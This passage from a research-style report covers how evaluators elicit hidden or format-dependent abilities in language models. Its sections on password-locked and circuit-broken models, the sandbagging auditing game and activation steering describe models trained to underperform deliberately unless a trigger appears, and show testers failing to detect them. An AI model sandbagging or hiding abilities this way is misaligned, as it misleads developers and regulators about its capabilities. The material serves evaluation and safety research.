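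A small network was then trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a particular switch would help. When this network controlled the switching, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the examination questions. The network used known answers only in training, so these gains could be obtained in practice. But they were small and varied across five random divisions of the problems, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points.

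### Right in at least one of ten languages

Suppose a model answers a four-option multiple-choice question in ten languages, choosing A four times, B three times, C twice and D once. Whichever option is correct, the model was right in at least one language. But a user with these ten answers still has to pick one, and the most common answer is right only if the correct option is A.

Over a whole test, a model that guessed at random in every language would score 25% in each of them. Yet it would be right in at least one of the ten on about 94% of the questions:

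1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

The 94% is an upper limit for any method of choosing among the ten answers. Reaching it would require picking the right answer whenever it was among the ten.

*Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit with a fairer comparison than most. Three open-weight models of about 70 billion parameters answered the same questions in 17 languages, and also answered repeated and paraphrased English versions the same number of times. The results below are for Qwen2.5-72B with four attempts, averaged over different choices of languages or English attempts.

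| Four attempts | GPQA, right at least once | GPQA, majority vote | MGSM, right at least once | MGSM, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same English question | 65.9% | 53.6% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| English paraphrases | 66.7% | 52.8% | 94.6% | 91.0% |
| Four languages | 70.0% | 51.7% | 95.8% | 91.7% |

GPQA questions have four options, so four random guesses would include the right one 68% of the time, about as often as Qwen's four attempts did. With all 17 languages, Gao and colleagues report an upper limit of around 90%, while 17 random guesses would reach 99%. The multilingual answers' lead on GPQA is therefore weak evidence of ability. If a model's guesses vary more in unfamiliar languages, one of them will more often be right by luck.

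MGSM is better evidence because its answers are numbers, so a guess would rarely be right. Attempts in four languages beat four repeated attempts in English by about 2 percentage points in all three models, or roughly five of the 250 problems. The models seem to solve a few problems in other languages that they miss in repeated English attempts. But the advantage disappeared under majority voting, which a user could do in practice.

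Other ways of choosing didn't recover it reliably either. When a model judged its own answers, the result was usually worse than a vote. When a model could pick its own language and the prompt allowed English, it nearly always picked English. One prompt told a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to choose from a list of languages that left out English, and the majority vote on GPQA rose to 66.3%, from 62.9% for English repeats. But the model still used English 99.9% of the time, so the other languages can't have caused the gain.

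### Picking the language in advance

A fair test has to fix the language before anyone sees the answer. Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) did this in *Language Specific Knowledge*. They sorted thousands of training questions into topics, found which of 16 languages a model did best in on each topic, and then used that language for new questions on the same topic. They tested nine open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters each.

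On BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday customs in different countries, this method scored 23.6% higher than English on average. That is a relative gain, so an English score of 50% would become about 62%. On Social IQa, which tests common sense about social situations, the average gain was 11.9%.

Two things suggest that these results don't reflect hidden cultural knowledge. Using a single language for all questions, chosen on the same training data, worked about as well on both tests as matching languages to topics. The gain on Social IQa is also hard to attribute to knowledge of a country, because its questions aren't about one.

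The English baseline looks suspicious too. On BLEnD, where each question has four options, Google's gemma-3-12b-it scored 24% in English, no better than guessing, but 51% when it chose the language itself. A model of that size should beat chance on simple English questions about customs, and a fault in the prompt or the scoring could have lowered its English score. Reading the raw replies would show whether other languages drew out knowledge that English did not, or only avoided the fault.

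The best support for the method comes from the third test, CultureAtlas, a set of questions about cultural norms. Choosing a language by topic did 10.4% better there, in relative terms, than the best alternative. *ExpLang* (2026) instead trains the model to choose its own thinking language.

### Knowing a country and knowing its language

A model can answer questions about a country well and still do badly in its language. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tested eight models on the geography, culture and history of nine countries. The models often answered questions about China, India and Japan better than questions about Germany or Spain, although they did poorly in Chinese and Hindi. They often answered questions about a culture better in English than in that culture's main language.

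Some models answer questions about local topics better in the local language than in English. Most models in *BertaQA* (2024) did worse in Basque than in English, even on Basque topics, but one with further training in Basque answered local questions best in Basque and general questions best in English. *MultiLoKo* (2025), which collected questions locally in 31 languages, found that models often did better in the local language, with Hindi as an exception.

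The language of a question can affect how well a model answers, even when the model doesn't reply in that language. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), almost all models answered Chinese and Korean factual questions better in the original language than in English translation. This was true even of Llama 3 models, which mostly replied in English. A local name or phrase in the question may be enough to help a model recall a fact.

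Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results by separating skill in a language from access to knowledge. They gave about 80 models questions with and without cultural content, in English and in 13 other languages. For each model they estimated an ability θ for each kind of question in each language, and for each question a difficulty b:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

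A change of d in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^d. For Telugu and Nepali, switching from English to the local language changed ability by −1.22 on questions without cultural content, but by only −0.27 on culture-specific ones. For sets of questions on which a model scores 60% in English:

- without cultural content, the local-language score would be about 31%
- with cultural content, it would be about 53%

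Zhang and colleagues interpret the difference between the two changes, 0.95, as better access to cultural knowledge through the local language. The difference was positive for 98% of the model-language pairs in their main comparison. But an evaluator who switches to Telugu would still see the score fall from 60% to 53%. The local language gave higher scores mainly where models were already good at it, as in Chinese and French, and for leading models such as GPT-5.4 in most languages.

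The design probably exaggerates the effect. The general questions were translated from English into the local languages, while the cultural questions were translated from the local languages into English. If translation tends to make questions harder, it would lower local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the cultural ones. Both errors would make asking in the local language look more helpful for retrieving cultural knowledge than it is. Native speakers discarded poor English translations of the cultural questions, which should reduce the problem but not remove it.

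### Local law, place names and traditional practice

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, avoided that imbalance by taking all their questions from native sources, mostly local examinations. The benchmark has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also sorted them into four kinds, agreeing with human annotators about 80% of the time on a sample of 100:

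- questions with no local content, such as physics
- questions whose answer depends on local rules or institutions, such as traffic law
- well-documented facts about a place, such as its capital
- knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk customs and regional cooking

The table gives accuracy in the original language minus accuracy in English, in percentage points.

| Model | No local content | Local rules | Well-documented facts | Local practice |
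|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +8.0 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +4.6 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +8.2 | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | +0.4 | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 4-31B | −1.2 | +1.3 | +2.1 | +6.0 |
| Qwen 3-32B | −7.3 | −3.6 | −9.9 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −16.3 | −6.7 | −19.2 | −5.9 |

Models had as many attempts in English as in the original language, and anyone could follow the rule of asking in the language of the country concerned. For Gemini, that rule achieves most of the possible gain. On questions with local content, Gemini scored 69.2% in English and 78.9% in the original languages. Knowing in advance which language was better for each question would have raised the score to about 83%.

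The benefit depends heavily on the model. On questions with local content, all four commercial models did better in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points, while 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English. The open-weight models struggled mostly with the languages themselves. Of the questions they got right in English, they missed nearly as large a share in the original language when the content wasn't local as when it was. Larger models were more accurate, but there was no reliable sign that size narrowed the gap with English.

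Three of the commercial models also did better in the original language on questions with no local content, where local knowledge can't help. But Zhang and colleagues found that leading models answered questions without cultural content better in English. The simplest explanation is that models do best in whichever language a question was first written in, because translation damages the question. People did not fully check the English versions in *INCLUDE-2.0*. About 28,000 of its questions are on language and linguistics, and those about spelling or grammar may have no usable English version.

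The first column of the table therefore gives a rough measure of the damage, and subtracting it from the other columns gives a fairer estimate of the local advantage. For the four commercial models, the original language still adds 5 to 8 points on local practice. On local rules, it adds about 7 points for Claude but only about 2 for the others. On well-documented facts, it adds close to zero.

The evidence is thus strongest for traditional practice, though even that estimate is probably somewhat high, since the names of dishes, instruments and rituals are harder to translate than physics. An advantage for local law is plausible because legal terms often lack exact English equivalents, but the results vary too much between models to rely on. There is hardly any direct evidence on place names. A model might well recognise a village's name better in the original script, since the name may have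 several English spellings and appear mostly in local records. Capitals and famous landmarks belong with the well-documented facts, where the language made little difference.

Averaged over all the models, asking in Chinese instead of English raised accuracy on regional questions from mainland China by 3.6 points but lowered it by 1.2 points on those from Hong Kong, although the two places share a language.

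Models seem to lack some knowledge in every language. On 13.6% of the questions about local facts and practices, the models as a group did no better than chance in either English or the original language, so translating those questions would not have helped. The share was 30% for Nigeria and 34% for Ghana.

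## Experiments in which the hidden ability is known in advance

Nobody knew beforehand how well GPT-3.5 could play chess. If no prompt had improved its play, researchers couldn't have told whether the model lacked the ability or they had missed the right prompt. To measure how often a search misses a hidden ability, researchers have to run it on models known to have an ability that they don't show by default.

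Few models with hidden abilities are known to occur naturally, so researchers make them. They train a capable model to do a task badly unless the prompt contains a certain string, the password. Then they measure how much of the ability someone can recover without the password. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, advises evaluators to test their procedures on these password-locked models. Most of this research responds to the worry that a model might one day deliberately underperform in tests, so its results apply less directly to prompt formats that hide an ability by accident.

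### Locking four skills

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment, reported in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets good answers from it. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know which prompt works.

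To lock a model, they trained it on two kinds of example:

- problem alone → a weak model's answer
- password + problem + password → a strong model's answer

The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Password: 1234", the opening moves of a chess game, or "Be careful when reading these questions." The model therefore learned to ignore phrases that resembled the password as well as unrelated text.

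| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

These models are all small by current standards, with one to seven billion parameters. Greenblatt and colleagues used separate problems for locking, unlocking and final scoring, so a model couldn't do well by remembering answers.

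### What a few correct answers restored

Greenblatt and colleagues first tried fine-tuning on correct answers, without the password. On the three tasks that require a long answer, training on a single demonstration, repeated hundreds of times, often recovered most of the hidden performance. They picked the training length that gave the best test score, which inflates the result slightly, but they chose from only three lengths.

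One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. This is harder to establish with an ordinary model, as Donoway and colleagues note, but with a locked model evaluators can use the password to confirm that the ability was already there.

The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps partly because each answer contains so little information. The correct letter out of four carries at most two bits, while a working program shows the model in detail what a good answer looks like.

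The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their performance with the password. More demonstrations of that quality didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation that fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier version of Claude.

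Training on one locked skill usually unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from a single branch of mathematics, a model did about as well across the whole subject as after 512 from all branches. Training also carried over between mathematics and code, and usually across MMLU, though how well depended on the subject. Surprisingly, training on one subject still unlocked others when each had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. The models seem to have learned a general distinction between answering well and answering badly, so that training on any one subject could shift them towards answering well in others.

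A lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually shallow. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking similar models locked after training, but the amount was still small.

### Rewards without demonstrations

Sometimes evaluators can recognise a correct answer but have none to show the model. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with several forms of reinforcement learning. In one, called expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the 64 best attempts. They repeated this 50 times.

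This can work only if the locked model occasionally succeeds. If it gets 10% of problems right, 640 attempts yield about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, they yield about six, and the other 58 examples are wrong answers picked at random. At 0%, every example is wrong, so training has no correct answers to reinforce.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining errors. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which hardly ever solves such problems. When the locked model had learned to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered essentially nothing. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations often helped.

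A format sweep might help in the same way. If a notation raised a model's success rate from 1% to 10%, the model would still look weak, but reinforcement learning would have ten times as many successful attempts to reinforce.

### Why later comparisons disagree about prompting

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both restore hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for code. Steering, which edits a model's internal activity while it runs, failed. *The Elicitation Game* also introduced circuit-broken models, a kind of locked model that is harder to unlock, with extra training that disrupts its internal activity when the password is missing.

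Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, ran several methods on the Mistral models from that study. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. "Opening words" means the researchers began the model's reply with a phrase committing it to giving the correct answer.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
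|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

On the ordinary locked models, five examples in the prompt did much better than fine-tuning on only four demonstrations. This appears to contradict what Greenblatt and colleagues found, but in their study fine-tuning needed hundreds of demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks.

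How prompting ranks against fine-tuning also depends partly on what the locked models were trained to withstand. Greenblatt and colleagues included a correctly answered example in their multiple-choice prompts during locking, so their models learned to answer badly even after seeing a right answer. The Mistral models evidently hadn't learned this as firmly. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their own models a poor test of prompting methods, because they made no special effort to train the models to resist clever prompts.

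Le and colleagues found a form of steering that does work on ordinary locks. They recorded a model's internal activity with and without the password and took the direction v in which the two differed. At a few layers, they then replaced the activity h with:

h − (h · v)v + tv

This replaces the component of h along v with t, the value found when the password is present. On eleven locked models, it recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between the locked and unlocked scores, about as much as fine-tuning. Steering had probably failed before because it moved the activity in the right direction but not far enough. In one model examined closely, accuracy stayed flat until the value had moved about 60% of the way to t, and then rose steeply.

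This is useful for studying locks, but less so for finding hidden abilities, because the recordings came from a model that had been given the password. Without the password, the method recovered only about 28%. It also recovered nothing on the circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built. On the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it seemed to recover 89% when judged only by the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%.

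### A blind test with ordinary models mixed in

The researchers in all these experiments knew which models had a lock, but an evaluator who doesn't know this has to decide whether a higher score means that an ability was hidden. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of them locked, and another team had to say which two.

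The testers first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they classified only one of the five models correctly. Their prompts included worked examples and 16 system prompts, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. One locked model, Cedar, gained less from these prompts than some ordinary models did. Even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised an ordinary model's score, and different models responded to different ones.

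With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the testers got two of the five right. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored Cedar's full performance, and later analysis showed it would have done the same for the second locked model, Oak. But the same fine-tuning also raised one ordinary model's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing a lock is easier than detecting one. An evaluator who only wants to know how capable a model is can use the higher score without determining why the first one was lower.

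The Oak results also show that training on one task does not always unlock others. Oak underperformed only on computer security puzzles, and training it on other tasks did not improve its performance on them. In the earlier experiments, the tasks used for training had also been locked, so training on a task that was never locked may not unlock others.

### Abilities that came before their prompts

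In locked models, someone has deliberately hidden the ability. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found unintentionally hidden abilities in small image-generating models.

The models drew a single object in a 32-by-32-pixel image, following a list of numbers that specified the object's colour and size. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles, but never small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, a model had to learn that colour and size can vary separately.

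Park and colleagues tracked this in a graph they call concept space, which has one axis for each concept. At intervals during training, they asked the model for small blue circles and had a classifier judge the images. They plotted the share with the right colour on one axis and the share with the right size on the other, so complete success is the point (1, 1). The model's path first went towards one of the classes it had seen. It drew large blue circles if colour differed more strongly in the training images, or small red ones if size did. Then the path turned sharply towards (1, 1). The ordinary accuracy and loss curves did not clearly show this turn.

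They suspected that the model could already draw small blue circles at the turn, even though it still drew the wrong thing when asked. So they took saved copies from throughout training and made the request in three ways:

- With an ordinary prompt, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps, and others never did.
- With an exaggerated prompt, which specified a stronger blue than the one wanted, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps.
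- When the researchers adjusted the model's internal representation of the request directly, all five again succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

The exaggerated prompt and the internal adjustment had no such effect earlier in training, so they can't have supplied the ability. Park and colleagues also took the part of a finished model that processes the request and put it into copies saved earlier in training. Copies from around 6,000 steps onward could then draw small blue circles, which is about when the other two methods began to work. Later training seems mostly to have connected ordinary requests to an ability the model already had.

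A version with photographs of faces gave a more extreme result. The training images showed two attributes, a woman and a hat, only separately. Adjusting the internal representation began to make the model combine them at around 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still couldn't do so after two million.

Incomplete labels made the problem worse. People seldom write "red strawberry" because they take the colour for granted, so an image generator may draw a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. To imitate this, Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from half the labels on red triangles, then asked the model for blue triangles. Exaggerated prompts worked after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. Gaps in the training data can therefore leave a model with an ability that plain requests fail to elicit.

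Park and colleagues only hypothesise that the same holds for generative models in general, and drawing circles is very different from playing chess or doing arithmetic. An exaggerated prompt also isn't strictly a change of format, since it specifies a different blue. Still, the timing suggests that a model tested partway through training may already have an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal. If a later version passes the same test, evaluators could mistake an ability that has become easier to elicit for a new one.

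### Passwords and notations

A sweep of prompt formats will almost never find a password, because passwords are arbitrary. Ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰ different strings, so even a billion attempts would cover a negligible fraction of them. Cedar's password was a string of reserved tokens that ordinary text doesn't contain.

An accidental trigger comes from the training data, so people can guess it. Anyone who knew that GPT-3.5's training data probably included many thousands of chess games in PGN could have guessed that PGN was worth trying. There are also few candidates. Twenty digit scripts, six punctuation styles and 30 languages make 3,600 combinations, and an evaluator could test the most plausible ones in an afternoon.

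Near misses also help evaluators find accidental triggers. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to ignore near misses, and the lock that Le and colleagues examined was either on or off. But format effects are usually more gradual, like those on GPT-3.5's chess, so an evaluator can follow partial improvements towards a better format.

Sometimes the trigger is just a different wording of the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counted questions that models missed in the original wording but answered correctly in at least one paraphrase. The gap between the share of questions answered correctly in at least one version and the share answered correctly in every version was widest for mid-level models and narrower for the strongest. Part of this gap comes from having several tries at each question, but a password would be harder to find than a paraphrase that works.

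A sweep that fails on a password-locked model may still be good at finding accidental triggers. Fine-tuning's success on locked models, by contrast, may exaggerate how well it works elsewhere. The locked models had just been trained intensively to answer well when the password was present, which probably made the good answers easy to elicit. For this reason, Greenblatt and colleagues expect ordinary elicitation failures to need more data, and consider their results less informative about such failures. Fine-tuning did not make GPT-3.5 play chess equally well across prompt formats.

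Other lessons apply better outside these experiments. Reinforcement learning needs some early successes to reinforce, whatever is suppressing the ability. Models without a lock also improve with new prompts and training, so a higher score alone doesn't show that a model had one.

A locked model would be a fairer test of a sweep of prompt formats if a format unlocked it, and researchers have already built two kinds of model that work this way. In one experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues used Spanish text with a plain-text notation for mathematics in place of a password. Some of their models solved problems well only in that format, and others only in English with the usual notation. A few demonstrations unlocked these models as easily as the password-locked ones.

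Oak's hidden ability appeared when the text describing its tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. It did badly on the security puzzles with four spaces and scored 13 percentage points higher with two. The testers apparently varied the instructions and examples but not the indentation, so they missed a format they could have found by simply trying different layouts.

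## What capability monitoring needs, and what current guidance asks for

The testers who overlooked Oak's indentation were only taking part in an exercise. A developer that makes the same mistake before releasing a model may tell regulators and the public that the model is less capable than it is. Many leading developers have committed to testing for dangerous abilities and set a danger threshold, a level of ability at which they will add safeguards or hold a model back. When a developer says a model is below the threshold, it is making a claim about what other people could get the model to do, and that claim can be false if the developer overlooked even one prompt format.

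Some of those people wouldn't have to search for the format. A user in Seoul might ask questions in Korean by default, even if every evaluator tested the model in English.

### How a format gap moves a score across a threshold

Suppose a developer has a test of 200 questions and sets the danger threshold at 70%, or 140 right answers. In the default format the model gets 128 right, or 64%, and the developer reports that it is below the threshold. If the format gap is 9 percentage points, the model would have got 146 right in its best format, or 73%, and the report is wrong. In the notation used earlier, the claim holds for every format in the set F only if:

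A(f₀) + format gap < threshold

Here a gap of 6 points or more makes the claim false. If the default score were 50%, the gap would have to be at least 20 points.

Gaps of 9 points occur in current models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored nearly 10 points higher on questions with local content when it read them in their original languages instead of English. But those were harmless exam questions, and most of the unusual formats in earlier sections lowered scores, so a gap of zero is probably more common than one of 9 points.

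A score of 64% on 200 questions has a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way, so even before considering format, the developer had reason to doubt that the model was below the 70% threshold. A safety margin helps with both sampling error and format gaps. If the developer decided to act at 60% instead, the default score of 64% would already trigger the extra safeguards. But a developer that has never measured a format gap can only guess how large the margin needs to be.

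### When a format gap hardly matters

If the threshold is 70%, a format gap of ordinary size won't lift a model that scores 20% over it. A model that scores 75% in the default format is already over the threshold, so a better format can't change the decision.

Stronger elicitation may also have removed most of the gap between the default format and the best one. Suppose that reasoning, tools and fine-tuning raise the model's default score from 64% to 67%, and that the best format, with the same help, reaches 68%. The 9-point gap in the plain test has shrunk to 1 point because the reasoning and the format fixed the same mistakes. Such overlap often seems likely. A model with a Python interpreter can multiply numbers written in any digits it can read, and a model that reasons first can rewrite an awkward prompt before it starts the task.

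The format gap that matters for the threshold is therefore the one that remains after the strongest elicitation, and evaluators can't know it is small without measuring it. For example, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on chess removed most of the differences between wordings but left a clear difference between presenting the moves in a single block and presenting them in separate messages.

The gap also matters less if the developer isn't relying on the model's weakness. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, distinguish three arguments for releasing a model:

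- It lacks the dangerous ability.
- It has the ability, but safeguards prevent harm.
- It is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

An overlooked format undermines the first argument directly. It affects the second mainly if the developer chose weaker safeguards because it underestimated the model.

### METR's three kinds of failure

METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation are meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work. Evaluators first do some basic elicitation, then judge how easily someone else could fix the remaining failures. METR sorts failures into three kinds, and format effects can fall into any of them.

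| Kind of failure | Meaning | Example from earlier sections | What to do in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Unrelated to ability, with a small fix that works on nearly all tasks | GPT-4 apologising that it couldn't read Burmese numerals | Fix it and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm on other tasks | Llama misjudging code that it understood better one character at a time | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on practice tasks and accept what remains |
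| Real | No obvious fix | GPT-4 getting the middle digits of a product wrong | Leave it as a failure |

A fixable failure can look like a real limit until somebody finds the fix. METR lists trouble with unavoidable mental arithmetic among the real failures, so an evaluator who followed such a list in 2023 would have accepted GPT-4's wrong answers to plain sums as a limit of the model. Adding commas removed more than nine-tenths of those errors. An evaluator who knew this would have seen the same errors as spurious, or at worst as a tradeoff.

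METR describes some signs of a spurious failure caused by a model's habits. Such failures tend to recur in the same direction, and an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject can notice and correct them. But that person wouldn't see a wrong digit in an eleven-digit sum as a formatting problem. Tallying the errors might have helped more, since nearly all of GPT-3.5's mistakes on the longer sums began at the fourth digit.

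METR also treats a low success rate on easy tasks as a possible sign of poor elicitation, and says that a model shouldn't be noticeably worse than its predecessors at the basic skills an agent needs. Comparing models with their predecessors would also have been useful in chess, where OpenAI's newer chat models at first played far worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR takes this to mean that they don't expect another team to do significantly better on the same test. An evaluator who has tried only one format can declare this in good faith. For example, the blogger dynomight could have done so for GPT-4o's chess about a week before finding a prompt that made it play well. METR suggests having a second team try to beat the score later, but this checks the declaration only if the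 second team tries something the first did not.

METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this method when it wrote them. The guidelines do not include trying other scripts or languages, but an evaluator who found a gain that way could use them to decide how to handle it.

### Guidance from governments

The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to requiring a wide search. Its staff are supposed to begin with a baseline and a pilot study, and to try every prompt technique that could improve performance. They also record negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Such records would be useful for prompt formats, because an evaluator who knew that Thai digits had failed on five earlier models could reasonably skip them on the sixth. The institute's summary of its protocol gives chain of thought as an example of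 a prompt technique but doesn't mention scripts or languages.

The institute also uses elicitation to estimate what different kinds of malicious users could do, since they vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Some of them can't use tools or fine-tuning, but changing a prompt's language or notation takes almost no skill or resources. Evaluators therefore have to count any format that elicits a capability, even when assessing the least capable attackers.

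*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers prompt settings in more detail. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published the document in July 2026 for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It lists "adjusting formatting to match model expectations" among the prompt changes evaluators might try, along with clearer instructions and more reasoning effort. It recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect, including for settings evaluators later discard.

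The Network recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets:

- two to five items for reading the model's answers and trying things by hand
- 70 to 80% of the items for choosing prompts and settings
- 20 to 30% for the final score, which evaluators don't look at until they have finished choosing

This keeps a format that did well by chance during the search from inflating the final score. On a test of 200 questions, however, it leaves only 40 to 60 for that score. A result of 64% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which is larger than the 9-point format gap in the example above. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more. A developer whose model is close to a threshold could follow the percentages on a small test and still not know whether the model crosses it.

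Two of the Network's principles conflict on prompt format. Comparability favours giving every model the same prompt, but the Network accepts that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do. It therefore allows evaluators who want to measure full ability to use different prompts for different models, as long as they score the answers the same way. A ranking of models and a test for a danger threshold may therefore need different formats, even when they use the same questions.

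The other principle, external validity, means that test results should hold in the real world. The Network advises evaluators to use prompts that resemble ordinary use rather than contrived ones. Taken literally, this advice rules out prompts that combine Persian digits with Thai instructions. It is also a reason not to test only in English if the model will have users in thirty countries.

The Network took these principles from NIST AI 800-2, a draft by the US standards agency NIST. NIST announced the draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until the end of March. The Network's guidance still linked to the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

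In November NIST opened another draft for comment until 22 February. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) concerns uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Studies of uplift usually have people work on a task with the model's help. The participants write their own prompts, so they may try formats that an evaluator wouldn't, but only the ones that occur to them. If all of them are English speakers, the study will miss abilities that appear only in other languages, as an English benchmark would.

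The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight, because developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Network, the Code's Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This requirement could support a demand for tests in several languages, since the EU has 24 official languages and a developer that tested only in English might struggle to show that its results hold for speakers of the others. That is an inference, though, and developers could meet the requirement in other ways.

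METR's guidelines, the UK institute's summary and the Network's document all allow evaluators to run a capability test in a range of scripts or languages, but none of them recommends it. An evaluator could follow every instruction in them and still write every question in English with the digits 0 to 9.

### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Developers set their thresholds in safety frameworks, documents explaining how they will manage severe risks. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. They measure what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and some companies have probably revised their frameworks since.

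The criteria include paired thresholds, so that if a measure of the model's ability reaches one level, the company's safeguards must reach another. Stelling and colleagues want these thresholds to include a safety margin because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. They also want companies to derive the thresholds from an explicit statement of how much risk they will accept.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining that acceptable risk. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, which makes the worked example above hard to apply. Anyone can calculate whether a 9-point format gap matters when the threshold is 70% on a named test, but a company whose threshold is "severe" risk can look at the new score before deciding whether it crosses the threshold.

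A mistaken claim can now have legal consequences. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A developer that promised thorough elicitation might have broken that promise if it missed an obvious format, but probably not if it missed an obscure one.

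### Settings missing from published tests

Readers can judge whether a format gap is likely only if they know how the evaluators wrote the questions. Published research seldom gives them enough information. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract the settings from thousands of papers on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Of the 3,052 papers where they could tell which settings applied, only 36 (1.18%) disclosed all of them.

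Papers disclosed prompting strategy more often than any other setting, at 71.9%. Only 5.6% of the papers on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had access to tools. The share of papers with full disclosure rose slowly, from 0.60% of those published in 2023 to 3.00% of those from 2026. None of the 705 education papers had full disclosure.

The settings in the audit don't include the language or script of the prompt, so a paper could disclose every one of them without revealing the prompt's format. The exact prompt would usually reveal it. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit, which found that 49.1% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the exact prompt.

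Most of these academic papers have nothing to do with dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for developers' own reports on tests of chemical and biological abilities. They point out that readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation.

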